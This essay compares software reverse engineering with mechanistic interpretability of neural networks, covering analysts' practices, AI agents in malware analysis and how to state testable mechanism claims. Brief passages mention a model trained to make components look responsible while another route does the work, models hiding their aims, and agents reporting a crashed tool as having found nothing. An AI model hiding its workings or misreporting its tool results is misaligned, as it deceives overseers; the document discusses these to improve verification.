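# What should count as having understood a neural network mechanism

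## Reverse engineering programs and neural networks

Reverse engineering means working out how a finished artifact functions by examining it, without its design plans. In software, the artifact is usually a binary, the compiled form of a program that a processor runs. It doesn't include the source code the programmers wrote. Analysts take binaries apart to find out what malware does, look for security holes, or repair old software whose source code is lost.

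Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, has borrowed the phrase "reverse engineering". Its researchers try to explain how the numbers inside a neural network, the kind of system behind current AI models, produce its behavior. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared their work to turning complicated binaries back into readable source code, and Neel Nanda made the same comparison when asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) what the field was. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) still describes the aim this way, with explanations of small parts eventually adding up to an account of the whole network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the same steps for an engine, a program or a network: taking it apart, proposing what each piece does, and testing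 the proposal.

How much the borrowed phrase is worth depends on how alike the two objects are.

### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Suppose a bank's program contains this line:

`if (account->balance < 100) account->flagged = 1;`

Suppose a bank's program flags any account holding less than 100. Compilation turns this into roughly four instructions. The first loads the number stored 8 bytes past a certain address, the second compares it with 100, the third skips the next instruction if the number is not smaller, and the fourth stores a 1 at the location 12 bytes past the same address. Compilation removes the words "account", "balance" and "flagged", along with any comment explaining why the bank flags these accounts. The same four instructions could belong to a controller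 that switches on a heater when a reading drops below 100, so we can't tell from them alone which program this is.

Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, report that compilation usually discards variable and function names, comments, and much of the type information (whether a number is a price, a character or a memory address). Loops turn into jumps, and data structures survive only as offsets like the 8 and the 12 above. Compilers also optimize by pasting one function's body into another, unrolling loops and reordering instructions, so the binary may not even follow the outline of the source. An analyst therefore cannot expect to recover the original text. The best available result is a reasonably readable program that behaves the same way, one of many that could have produced the binary. *Decaf* (2026) is fairly optimistic about how much of the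 lost structure tools can partly restore. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on binaries, is less optimistic. It counts design intent among the possible losses and adds that no automatic method can recover a program's meaning perfectly in general, because of known limits on computability.

A disassembler translates a program's raw bytes into named instructions. A decompiler goes further and produces something resembling C; Hex-Rays, Ghidra and Binary Ninja are common ones. Both are tools for static analysis, which studies code without running it. A debugger runs the program and lets the analyst pause it at a chosen point (a breakpoint), inspect or change its memory, and see which function called which. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* gives an example from the reverse engineer Itay Yona. To find where Photoshop checks a serial number, the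 analyst sets a breakpoint on every call that opens a pop-up window, enters a wrong number, sees which breakpoint triggers, and follows the chain of calls back to the check. A sandbox is an isolated machine in which a suspect program can run while the analyst logs the files it touches and the connections it opens. Debuggers and sandboxes are tools for dynamic analysis, which shows what the program actually did, but only in the runs that somebody tried. Static analysis can also cover code that none of those runs reached, but its results are approximate.

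### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. The simplest unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.8, the inputs 2 and 1 give 0.2, while the inputs 1 and 2 give −1.1, which the function replaces with 0. These outputs are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same.

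Most language models are transformers, which arrange these steps in layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). The model first splits a text into tokens, words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each position:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, leaving aside a rescaling step.

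An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. Elhage and colleagues stress that it does this through two separable calculations. One assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, with the weights summing to 1. The other determines what the head takes from those positions and adds to the current one. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own result to the stream. The blocks of neurons between the attention steps (MLPs, for multi-layer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs, so they left them out of their small models.

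Some neurons stand for one thing, but most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual unit of analysis is therefore now the feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that tracks a concept and changes the related behavior when someone strengthens or suppresses it.

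Suppose a network has two neurons, and "French text" adds (0.8, 0.6) to their activations while "legal text" adds (0.6, −0.8). The first neuron is polysemantic, since it responds strongly to both concepts. But the two directions are at right angles, so measuring along each one separates the concepts perfectly. A third concept would interfere with these measurements, because any third direction in the plane must overlap at least one of the others by 0.71 or more, where 1 means that they coincide. In thousands of dimensions, there is room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this room to represent far more features than they have dimensions. Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis because polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, as in the two-concept case above.

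A circuit is a subset of these components and connections which, somebody proposes, produces a particular behavior.

A trained neural network has no source code that spells out how it turns inputs into outputs. Engineers write the architecture and the training procedure. The procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts, in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei repeats a saying of his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

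### Olah's comparison

Olah's informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) gives the fullest version of the analogy, pairing items in one field with their counterparts in the other.

| Reverse engineering a program | Reverse engineering a network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
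| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A laboratory has code for its model, but as the second row shows, that code corresponds to the processor. Even a perfect decompilation of it would yield only matrix multiplications, which are the same for every task, and would not show what the matrices do.

Olah compares neural networks to ordinary programs to argue that understanding them is possible. A passage of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^94 forms, so nobody will learn what a model does by trying inputs one after another. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to try, but people can understand them because the code is a compact description that covers every input. A network's weights are a finite description too. People can read code because they can divide the program's memory into variables,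 and `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what x and y are. Olah therefore concludes that finding the network's variables is arguably the central task.

The argument is a good reason to try reverse engineering networks, but weaker evidence that it will succeed. A program's variables are easier to locate because instructions refer to particular addresses and hardware mostly works in whole bytes. MLP neurons offer a little similar help, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The residual stream offers none, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Yona's "big disanalogy" is that a program usually represents its inputs in standard, easily recognized ways, whereas finding the representations in a network is a large part of the work.

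It is also disputed whether large neural networks are too big to understand. Olah observes that operating systems are also enormous and that people often come to understand them eventually. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* replies that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Software analysts rarely translate a whole program and mostly don't try to, so the software precedent supports only Olah's hope of understanding chosen parts.

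### Differences that matter for checking a claim

Program instructions are discrete and exact. The comparison with 100 has two outcomes, so balances of 99 and 3 lead to the same next step. Someone who has read those four instructions correctly knows what they do for every possible balance. In a network, contributions come in degrees. Suppose a model must choose between a right and a wrong next word, and its final scores favor the right one by 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 95 percent. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can split that margin by source. If two heads directly supply 2.5 and everything else supplies 0.5, the heads' share alone would give the right word a probability of 92 percent, and the rest alone would give it 62 percent. Either share would still favor the right word. (Removing the heads might not reduce the margin by exactly 2.5, because later layers would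 respond differently.) Whether a function in Photoshop checks the serial number has a yes-or-no answer, but to say that the two heads perform the task, someone must choose how large a contribution is enough.

Programs also have human authors. Yona advises thinking as the programmer thought, because a behavior may have many possible implementations but only a few that a person would pick. This narrows the hypotheses before any testing starts. A trained network has no programmer whose habits could narrow them in the same way. Sharkey and colleagues mention small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, using a Fourier method, built from sines and cosines, that few people would have guessed. AI Frontiers goes further and calls it a mere assumption that networks contain specific, human-graspable processes to find. That seems too strong as a claim about every behavior,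 since researchers have found some such processes. Knowing what training tends to produce can partly substitute for knowing an author's intentions. Nanda told AXRP that one simple circuit, first found in two-layer models, had appeared in every transformer he and his colleagues had examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. This doesn't establish how much of a large network consists of such recurring patterns.

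Because people write programs, developers of decompilers can test their tools against the original source code. They can compile code they already have, run the decompiler on the result and compare its output with the original. Of the 116 machine-learning studies that Shimane and colleagues examined in detail, 89 supported their claims by matching outputs against references. A language model's method for choosing a pronoun has no original source code, so researchers can't check an explanation of it in this way.

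A string-copying routine in a program may have a hundred callers, but it copies strings for all of them. A neuron can have several different jobs, and according to Sharkey and colleagues, so can an attention head. A description of a head can therefore be right for one body of text and wrong for another, and disabling the head may damage behavior unrelated to the claim being tested. One job can also involve several parts of a network. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where researchers found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

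Code coverage, the share of a program's code that ran while the analyst was watching, loses its meaning here. In a standard transformer practically every weight takes part in every calculation, so one input achieves full coverage and reveals next to nothing. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, are a partial exception.)

Neural networks are easy to experiment on. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages over studying brains: researchers can record every neuron on millions of inputs without noise, read every connection, silence any neuron or set it to any value, and share the identical network with a colleague. A debugger gives a software analyst similar powers, but programs are brittle. Copying a piece of memory from one running program into another will probably cause a crash, whereas a network still produces an answer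 when an activation from one input's run is copied into another's. This makes experiments easier to run, but it also means researchers get no error message when an intervention pushes the network into a state that no real input would produce.

### One claim and a skeptic

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering (follow-up to “cars and elephants”)*, a short skeptical post, says that one argument for the approach probably assumes that people will reliably recognize a good interpretation.

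Take a text that mentions "Ada Quill" and, some lines later, reaches "Ada" again. Language models tend to continue with "Quill". Elhage and colleagues traced this sort of copying in small models to what they named induction heads. At each position, a head in an early layer adds a record of the token just before, so that the stream at "Quill" now contains "preceded by Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer gives most of its weight to the position carrying that record, and copies the token it finds there into the prediction. Suppose a researcher now says of a much larger model: "these two heads perform task T", where T is completing repeated names. A skeptic could ask:

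- Which texts count as T? English prose, computer code, random strings of tokens? And does "perform" mean that the two heads suffice, or that the model fails without them?
- If silencing them lowers the probability of "Quill" from 95 to 62 percent, what supplies the 62?
- Do other heads do the same work, or take it over when these two are missing?
- What else do the two heads do, on texts with no repeated names?
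- What will the model write after "Ada Quill … Ada Moss … Ada", and does the explanation yield an answer before anyone runs it?
- Could another pair of heads, or another description of this pair, pass every test so far?
- Can anyone show that no text makes the heads behave differently, as opposed to never having met one?
- If someone had trained the model to make these heads look responsible while another route did the work on certain inputs, which of the results would have come out differently?

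## How binary analysts decide that they know what code does

A skeptic could put nearly all of these questions to someone who claims to understand a piece of software. Binary analysts seem to have no agreed rule for how many they must answer. We know about their habits from a few small studies based on watching analysts at work, interviewing them or reading their reports.

### Sixteen reverse engineers at work

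Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, came closest to observing the work directly. They asked 16 experienced reverse engineers to choose a program they had recently taken apart and go through the job again on a video call, sharing their screens and explaining their decisions. Eleven mainly searched for security holes, four mainly analyzed malware, and one did both. The original jobs had taken from several hours to weeks.

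The analysts' work had three phases. In the overview phase, they tried to find out roughly what the program did and which parts deserved attention. Fifteen of them listed the binary's readable text and its API calls, which are requests to the operating system or a library, for instance to open a file.

In sub-component scanning, the analysts skimmed the promising functions for patterns they recognized. One malware analyst saw the addresses of several well-known websites, then code that tried to connect to each, then a check on whether an attempt had succeeded. He concluded that the malware was testing for an internet connection, because in his experience that is what such code usually does.

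The analysts began focused experiments once scanning the code had given them a specific question. Thirteen of the 16 ran the code under conditions they had chosen, to see whether it behaved as they expected. One had worked out that a program would probably reach a vulnerable function only if it received two files with a particular string in the first line. She ran the program in a debugger with that input and inspected its memory at the suspect point. The analysts then went back to scanning with new questions based on the answers, and repeated the process until they found what they were looking for.

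Analysts often stopped reading code early. In a card-game exercise, one participant was reading a short function line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51, which he took for a deck of cards. It also set a variable named "hold", a poker term, to values from 0 to 4. He was satisfied with that and went back to the calling function.

Analysts who stopped early sometimes still had a conclusive answer. Another participant wanted to know whether a program could read a variable before anything had written to it, a mistake that attackers can sometimes exploit. A second function was supposed to set the variable, and there were four routes through it. Two wrote to the variable. The other two returned −1 without writing to it, which made the main program exit. So the dangerous read could not happen on any input. He could be certain because there were only a few separate routes to check.

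Eight participants rewrote a segment of code in a high-level language, based on what they thought it did, and five looked for a public implementation of the algorithm they suspected. They then compared the outputs of this reference implementation with those of the original program. One analyst thought that a piece of malware was encrypting data with the Blowfish cipher. He downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the function in the malware. Then he ran both on a file of zeros to find out whether the malware used standard Blowfish or a modified version.

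For a cipher, one test file is quite strong evidence. Blowfish turns 8 bytes at a time into 8 scrambled bytes, so an unrelated function would match it on one block by luck about once in 2^64 (18 quintillion) tries. Before it encrypts anything, Blowfish also runs itself 521 times to build its internal tables from the key, and each run starts from the result of the one before. If the malware's author had altered the steps or the starting constants, the same key would very probably have produced different output.

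Most code does not mix its inputs like this. Suppose an analyst rewrites the bank program that flags balances below 100, but the new version flags balances below 50. The two versions differ only on balances of at least 50 but under 100, so the analyst would have to test one of those to notice the mistake. Even for the cipher, a match on one file could not reveal an extra branch that switches to a different key on a certain date.

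Nine participants sometimes read code line by line, usually because the question concerned only a few simple lines or because the program was hard to run. Nobody Votipka and colleagues observed read more than 50 lines this way, because it is slow. In an earlier experiment they cite, people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines. At that pace, a 300,000-line program would take at least 1,300 hours.

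Nine also used decompilers, although decompilers make mistakes. One said that his friends disapproved, but he trusts Hex-Rays because he knows it "is only wrong in specific ways". If it shows him an infinite loop that no programmer would have written, he blames the decompiler and can check the underlying instructions.

Votipka and colleagues recorded how these analysts decided that they understood the code, but did not measure how often they were right. The counts are also rough, since a participant who didn't mention a method may still use it, and three participants used practice programs in their demonstrations because their usual work was confidential.

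Attackers can test their conclusions more clearly, because a forged license key, for example, either works or doesn't. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, 2017) studied reports on three protected applications by penetration testers, people whom companies pay to attack their products. The testers had to forge a valid license key for one application, log in to another without valid credentials, and defeat the copy protection of a media player.

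The testers guessed how a protection worked and then looked for confirmation, sometimes by studying a simpler program with a similar protection. Failed attacks also helped. When a debugger would not attach to one application, a tester noticed that something was already tracing the process and guessed that the application did this to keep other debuggers out.

The testers generally preferred to get past a protection without undoing it. For example, if an application decrypts its own code before running it, an attacker can copy the decrypted code without learning how the decryption works. Attackers need to know where a protection acts and what would satisfy it, which can be much less than a full account of the mechanism. However, the testers wrote their reports as narratives afterwards, so their reasoning may look tidier than it was.

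### How the product sets the depth

Malware analysts usually have nothing as decisive as a forged key to show for their work. What they deliver varies a great deal, and Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, found that it largely determines how they work and how much they find out. They interviewed 21 analysts from 18 companies and sorted 20 of them into three tiers, according to the kind of evidence each extracts. (The remaining analyst had described too little of his work to classify.)

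| Tier | Analysts | Typical product | What the analyst must find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A blocklist of files, internet addresses and domain names | Which items identify the malware |
| 2 | 12 | A behavior report, a detection signature or a family label | What the malware does to a computer and over the network |
| 3 | 7 | A profile of the attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures | How the parts of an attack fit together, and how the methods change |

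The analyst who made blocklists used a simple tool to extract the readable text from a suspicious program. He blocked the domain names he found and the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the file changes. This can stop an attack without anyone knowing what the code does, but it fails once the attacker recompiles the program and registers a new domain.

To write a behavior report, an analyst also has to know which files the malware writes, which settings it changes and which servers it contacts. Most analysts in this group learned this mainly by running the malware in a sandbox. A signature based on these actions can recognize a new version that has a different hash but behaves the same way. Analysts still have to interpret the sandbox's log, and one warned that people often misread the results because they don't know what Windows and Adobe software normally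 do.

Analysts who profile attackers follow an attack through several stages, since the first program may do little except download the next. One of these analysts works out the protocol a piece of malware uses to communicate with its operators' servers, then uses it himself to collect new malicious files and lists of targets from servers that are still running. This is one of the more demanding tests in the study, because he would probably get nothing useful back if he had misunderstood the protocol in some important way.

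Analysts also go deeper when a shallower method fails. One described running a sample in a virtual machine first, then on a physical computer in case the malware had detected the virtual one, and opening a disassembler only if neither run showed anything. Another said that malware often stops being active within hours or days, so he dealt only with new samples, and a complete account of one would often arrive too late to be useful.

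An analyst still has to decide when to stop. *What do malware analysts want from academia?* (Botacin, 2024) surveyed 21 professionals and found no uniform criterion for investigating a sample further. All of them ran samples more than once at least some of the time, but only five always did, and many relied on a feeling that there was more to find. Their criteria may differ partly because 19 of them had taught themselves malware analysis or learned it on the job.

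One of Botacin's respondents said that public sandboxes work for detection but not for response. A sandbox log showing that a program contacted a known malicious server is enough to raise an alarm, but someone cleaning up an infected network also needs to know how the program got in and what else it changed.

### Educated guesses and what supports them

Itay Yona, the reverse engineer behind the Photoshop example, considers full and rigorous reverse engineering a massive waste of time, according to Nanda's notes of their call. Analysts start with strong expectations and look for "a few bits of data" to narrow them down. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities, so an analyst with eight equally likely explanations needs three bits to identify the right one. Yona said that beginners trace every variable and memory location, while experts ask what the code is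 for and examine only the parts that matter closely. This surprised Nanda, who had thought the goal was to turn the whole program back into source code.

Yona gives the example of searching for the code that decompresses images. Receiving data from the part of a program that loads images is only weak evidence that a function decompresses them, because many functions receive that data. Heavy use of floating-point multiplication (multiplying numbers with fractional parts) is stronger evidence, because decompression involves a lot of it and most other code does little.

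Suppose that 1,000 functions handle image data and 100 of them take part in decompression, and that 90 percent of those 100 do a lot of multiplication, compared with 2 percent of the other 900. Then 90 decompression functions and 18 others multiply heavily. Seeing heavy multiplication in a function therefore raises the probability that it does decompression from 10 percent to 83 percent. That is plenty for deciding where to look next, but a poor basis for telling a customer that the program is safe.

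Two people who replied to the notes thought the notes left out much of what makes such guesses reliable. One objection was that, in technical work generally, experts can skip the details because they once learned them rigorously, and that nobody should discourage beginners from learning them rigorously too. Yona agreed that studying the machine in detail comes first, but said that most people he knew already had that knowledge and lacked the skill to use it effectively.

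Someone who works on automated reverse engineering also replied that, before a person looks at a large binary, a tool such as Ghidra may spend hours finding the functions, tracing how data moves between them and producing readable code. Those methods took decades to develop, and without them the expert would have little readable code to skim.

Interpretability researchers have less of both. Nanda thought at the time that the field was still mostly building its intuitions by working through details. He could imagine researchers one day scanning a large network for patterns they had understood in small ones, but he called such evidence non-rigorous. An educated guess about a network may well be right, but it has less experience behind it than the guess about a deck of cards.

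### When an AI does the analysis

Language-model agents can now run disassemblers and debuggers and write up what they find. This makes the informal standard harder to rely on, because an agent can produce confident claims faster than anyone can test them. Researchers therefore need a way to score the claims, but the scores have problems too.

*SoK* covers 246 papers on AI-assisted analysis of binaries. About two thirds deal with tasks that have a limited set of answers, such as whether a file is malware or which known function a piece of code resembles. A fifth deal with open-ended output, such as names, summaries and reconstructed source code. The survey's main concern is the gap between the evidence a model is given and researchers' claims about what it understands.

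Some of that distance comes from proxy labels, which researchers use when nobody has verified the true ones. Experts have verified the family of relatively few malware samples, so researchers often take family names from antivirus products. In one widely used dataset, about 40 percent of the labels are noise. If those labels are all wrong, a model that named every family correctly would score about 60 percent, and one that had learned to repeat the antivirus products' mistakes could score higher.

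The metrics can also mislead. BLEU, a common score for generated text, counts the sequences of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference description of a function is "closes the network connection when the program exits". The answer "shuts down the socket at termination" means roughly the same thing but scores zero, because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. BLEU gives 0.84 out of 1 to "opens the network connection when the program exits", which describes the opposite action.

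Different programs often contain the same library functions, so a model's training data may include much of its test data. Models are also trained on the output of disassemblers and decompilers, which contains errors. The participant who distrusted infinite loops in Hex-Rays could correct for the decompiler's errors, but a model trained on that output may learn them.

Some researchers now recompile the code a model reconstructs and check whether it runs and passes tests. This is close to what the analyst did with Blowfish, and it is much better evidence of understanding than shared words are. But *SoK* finds that the field has no consistent way to get from a model's output to a validated account of what the code means.

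Another response is to make the agent show its evidence. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an agent that reverse engineers a file without knowing where it came from and decides whether it is malicious. The agent summarizes the important functions one by one and adds each result to a "chain of evidence", a log that a human reviewer can follow. It can also call a separate validator, which compares the claims in the agent's report with this log and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers.

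In one test, the agent suggested that a function was meant to interfere with debuggers, and the validator flagged the claim as unsupported. Engineers later fixed the problem by updating the decompiler's rules. The file was still malicious because it shut down antivirus programs, so checking only the final verdict would not have exposed the mistake.

In a test on Windows drivers, Microsoft's Project Ire agent caught 83 percent of the malicious files, and 98 percent of the files it flagged were malicious. Microsoft then gave it nearly 4,000 files that its other automated systems had failed to classify. This time 89 percent of the flagged files were malicious, but the agent caught only 26 percent of the malware and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the harmless files. Those percentages imply that it caught about 580 of roughly 2,200 malicious files and raised about 70 false alarms. Current models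 would probably do better.

Verdicts about whether software is malicious are still hard to check. Microsoft points out that malware classification has no "computable validator", so only expert review can settle a disputed case. A classification can be disputed because some features, such as defenses against reverse engineering, appear in both harmless and malicious software.

A log of evidence helps only if someone examines it. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, Zeltser (2026), who created a widely used malware analysis toolkit, leaves verification and the final conclusion to the human analyst, even when an AI agent plans the work and runs the tools. Zeltser advises analysts to ask for the tool output behind each finding, confirm that the output is in the log, and check that the agent hasn't reported a crashed tool as having found nothing. Analysts should also describe the sample to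 the agent in neutral terms, because it may adopt whatever verdict the wording implies, and confirm each important claim by another method.

He also suggests asking whether the evidence is a string, code capable of the behavior, or an observation of the sample doing it. An agent's report can make all three sound equally certain. Suppose an agent reports that a program records keystrokes. The word "keylog" in the binary could belong to a list of rival programs that the malware deletes. A function that reads the keyboard is better evidence, but perhaps nothing ever calls it. If test keystrokes turn up in a file that the program has written, the program does record them, at least on that machine.

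*Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) gives an example of the gap between reading code and watching it run. Botelho had Anthropic's Claude write eight detection rules for a piece of malware from static analysis alone, then run the malware on a test machine. Four of the rules did not fire. Claude investigated and revised them, and then all eight fired. Botelho works for the company whose security platform he was demonstrating, and the final result shows only that the rules fit the sample Claude used to correct them. The four initial failures are more informative, because the rules had presumably looked fine until the malware ran.

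### Accepting what works

Most of this work follows an implicit rule, although none of the analysts puts it quite this way. They accept a claim about code when it yields something that works, such as a license key that the program accepts or a signature that detects its target. They expect errors to show up as failures in use, and they go back to the code when that happens. This is a good working standard because it is easy to apply, keeps the effort in proportion to the purpose, and doesn't require anyone to define understanding.

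It depends on failures being visible, though. A rule that blocks a harmless program soon draws complaints, while one that misses malware may go unnoticed for months. In the test on hard files, about 70 owners of harmless software would have had reason to object to Project Ire's verdicts. The roughly 1,640 malicious files it missed would have been discovered only through some other check or through the damage they did.

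A countermeasure can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong. Suppose an analyst believes that a program sends stolen passwords to a certain domain, but it actually downloads updates from there. Blocking the domain stops the traffic either way, so the analyst can't discover the error from the block's success. The error will show up only if someone uses the explanation for another purpose, such as deciding whether thousands of employees must change their passwords. Success in one use is evidence for the parts of a claim that the use depends on, but little evidence for the rest.

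Claims about neural networks often get even less feedback. If a researcher publishes a false claim that two attention heads complete repeated names, no license check rejects it and no customer complains. Someone has to state what the claim should be useful for before anyone can test whether it is.

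## Stating what is claimed about a network, and for what use

Suppose silencing the two heads lowers the probability of "Quill" from 95 to 62 percent. One researcher could say this confirms that the heads "perform task T", because the drop is large. Another could say it refutes the claim, because the model still usually gets the name right. They disagree only about what "perform task T" means. Before anyone can test such a claim, its author has to specify the behavior, the input distribution, the level of description and the intended use.

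### The four parts of a claim

A claim about a behavior needs to specify how the behavior is measured. Suppose a text mentions Ada Quill and Tom Moss and then reaches "Ada" again. With part of the network disturbed, the model gives "Quill" and "Moss" a score of 1 each and the ordinary word "said" a score of 2. If these are the only options, "Quill" has a probability of 21 percent. Restoring a certain head lowers the score of "said" to 0 and changes nothing else. The probability of "Quill" doubles to 42 percent, but so does that of "Moss", so the model still doesn't favor the correct surname. A researcher who tracked only the probability of "Quill" would wrongly conclude that the head completes names, when it only lowered the score of an ordinary word.

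*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes an imaginary audit that finds this mistake in a study of a medical model. The study reports which components detect the signs of a heart attack, and it measures success by the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors reproduce the results, then measure the gap between the scores for "urgent" and "non urgent". Several components that had looked important have no effect on the gap or narrow it. The auditors reject the central claim, although the rest of the study was sound.

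The input distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, over which someone makes or tests a claim. With an invented name like Ada Quill, the model can get the surname only from the text. With a famous name, it may have learned the surname in training. Suppose the two heads supply 2.5 of a 3.0-point margin on invented names but 0.5 of a 4.0-point margin on famous ones. They then supply 74 percent of the average margin in a collection with 90 percent invented names, but 18 percent in one with 90 percent famous names. The network is the same in both cases, so whether the heads supply most of the margin depends on the mix of names in the texts.

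A claim about a mechanism can describe its parts (which heads), its algorithm (what steps they carry out) or its purpose (what the steps achieve, and why training would produce them). The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar distinction in 1982. A claim at one level can fail while claims at the others hold. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the algorithm for a task can stay fairly constant across training and model size while the components that carry it out change. A claim that names two heads may therefore be wrong about the next version of a model even if that version uses the same algorithm.

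The use of a claim about a network determines how good the claim has to be. An engineer who wants to know why a model's summaries attach the wrong surname to people only needs a good place to start looking. A hospital that plans to silence the two heads to stop a model from repeating patients' surnames needs to know that the model can't do so without them. With the heads silenced, the model would still prefer the right surname 62 percent of the time when choosing between two, so the plan would fail.

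Here is the sample claim with each field filled in, for the engineer's use:

| Field | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | "task T" | After a repeated first name, the model scores the surname that went with it above another surname from the same text. The measure is the difference between the two scores. |
| Input distribution | Unstated | English news articles of up to 1,000 tokens, each with two invented full names, one of whose first names appears again later |
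| Level of description | "these two heads perform" | Parts and algorithm: at each surname, head A records which first name came just before. At the repeated first name, head B finds the matching record and copies the surname. |
| Use | Unstated | Showing engineers where to look first when a summary attaches the wrong surname |

The author should also say in advance what would refute the claim. It would be reasonable to reject it unless replacing both heads' outputs with their averages over these articles removes at least 80 percent of the score difference. A fall from 3.0 to 0.5 would pass, because it removes 83 percent. The 80 percent threshold is a choice, and the hospital would have to choose a stricter one. Passing would support only the part of the claim that names the heads, and the steps attributed to A and B would need separate tests.

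### How much detail makes an explanation

Even the rewritten claim leaves out nearly everything in the network, including whatever supplies the last 0.5. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for years about whether omissions like this make an explanation worse.

Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), doubt that the trained network is the best thing to describe. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, but training produces millions of weights. They argue that the code is far easier to understand than its result, and conjecture that the same holds for brains and the rules by which they develop and learn. Applied to the sample claim, their approach would explain the copying mechanism by the training data, where names recur, and by a procedure that rewards predicting the next word.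 That is a decent explanation of why the mechanism exists, but it doesn't identify which heads an engineer should examine.

Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that adding detail improves a mechanistic explanation only if the detail is relevant. In their account, an explanation is complete when it includes everything relevant to a particular contrast, meaning why one thing happened rather than a specified alternative. "Why 'Quill' and not 'Moss'?" and "why 'Quill' and not 'said'?" are different questions. A head that raises the scores of all surnames equally helps answer the second question, but its effect cancels out in the first. The engineer's claim about "Quill" and "Moss" can therefore leave that head out without becoming less complete.

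This makes a complete explanation sound more attainable, since it no longer has to cover every weight. But finding out which parts are relevant can still require examining parts that the explanation leaves out.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi separate whether an explanation is valid from whether it is good. They say a mechanistic explanation should concern the network itself (and not, for example, the software around it), refer to things that exist inside it, trace a chain of causes, and be open to refutation. Both its intermediate steps and its final answer should match the network's. A rule such as "find the earlier 'Ada' and repeat the next word" could predict every output correctly and still fail this standard, because it doesn't describe the network's intermediate steps.

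Several valid explanations may still compete. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them by virtues taken from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, breadth and being hard to vary. "The heads help with names" is easy to vary, because its author could adjust it to fit almost any result. The account of head A's record and head B's copying is harder to vary, because it would be wrong if the record were missing. The virtues can conflict, and a stated use helps settle which matter most. An engineer may prefer a simple account that is right about most news articles to a complicated one that also covers poetry.

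### The ambitious and pragmatic views

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about their whole field. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives the ambitious view in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which says the goal is to fully understand how neural networks work. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, which give a few bits of information at a time and can mislead, while a proper debugger reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects full understanding to matter most when a model's outward behavior can't distinguish between hypotheses, as when the model hides its aims. He also thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

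Gao admits that "full understanding" has no watertight definition. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group, has proposed one based on estimating a network's performance from its weights. Gao thinks the field can measure progress anyway, for instance by removing everything outside a proposed circuit and checking whether the behavior remains. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures he and his colleagues can think of, so they use weaker ones and try to raise the standard over time.

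Gao's main evidence of progress is a comparison of circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model picks the right name to end a sentence about two people. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 internal channels, and they did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team has since explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. That is a big improvement, but it was shown in new models that the team trained and designed to have few connections. Gao guesses that the methods will extend to existing models.

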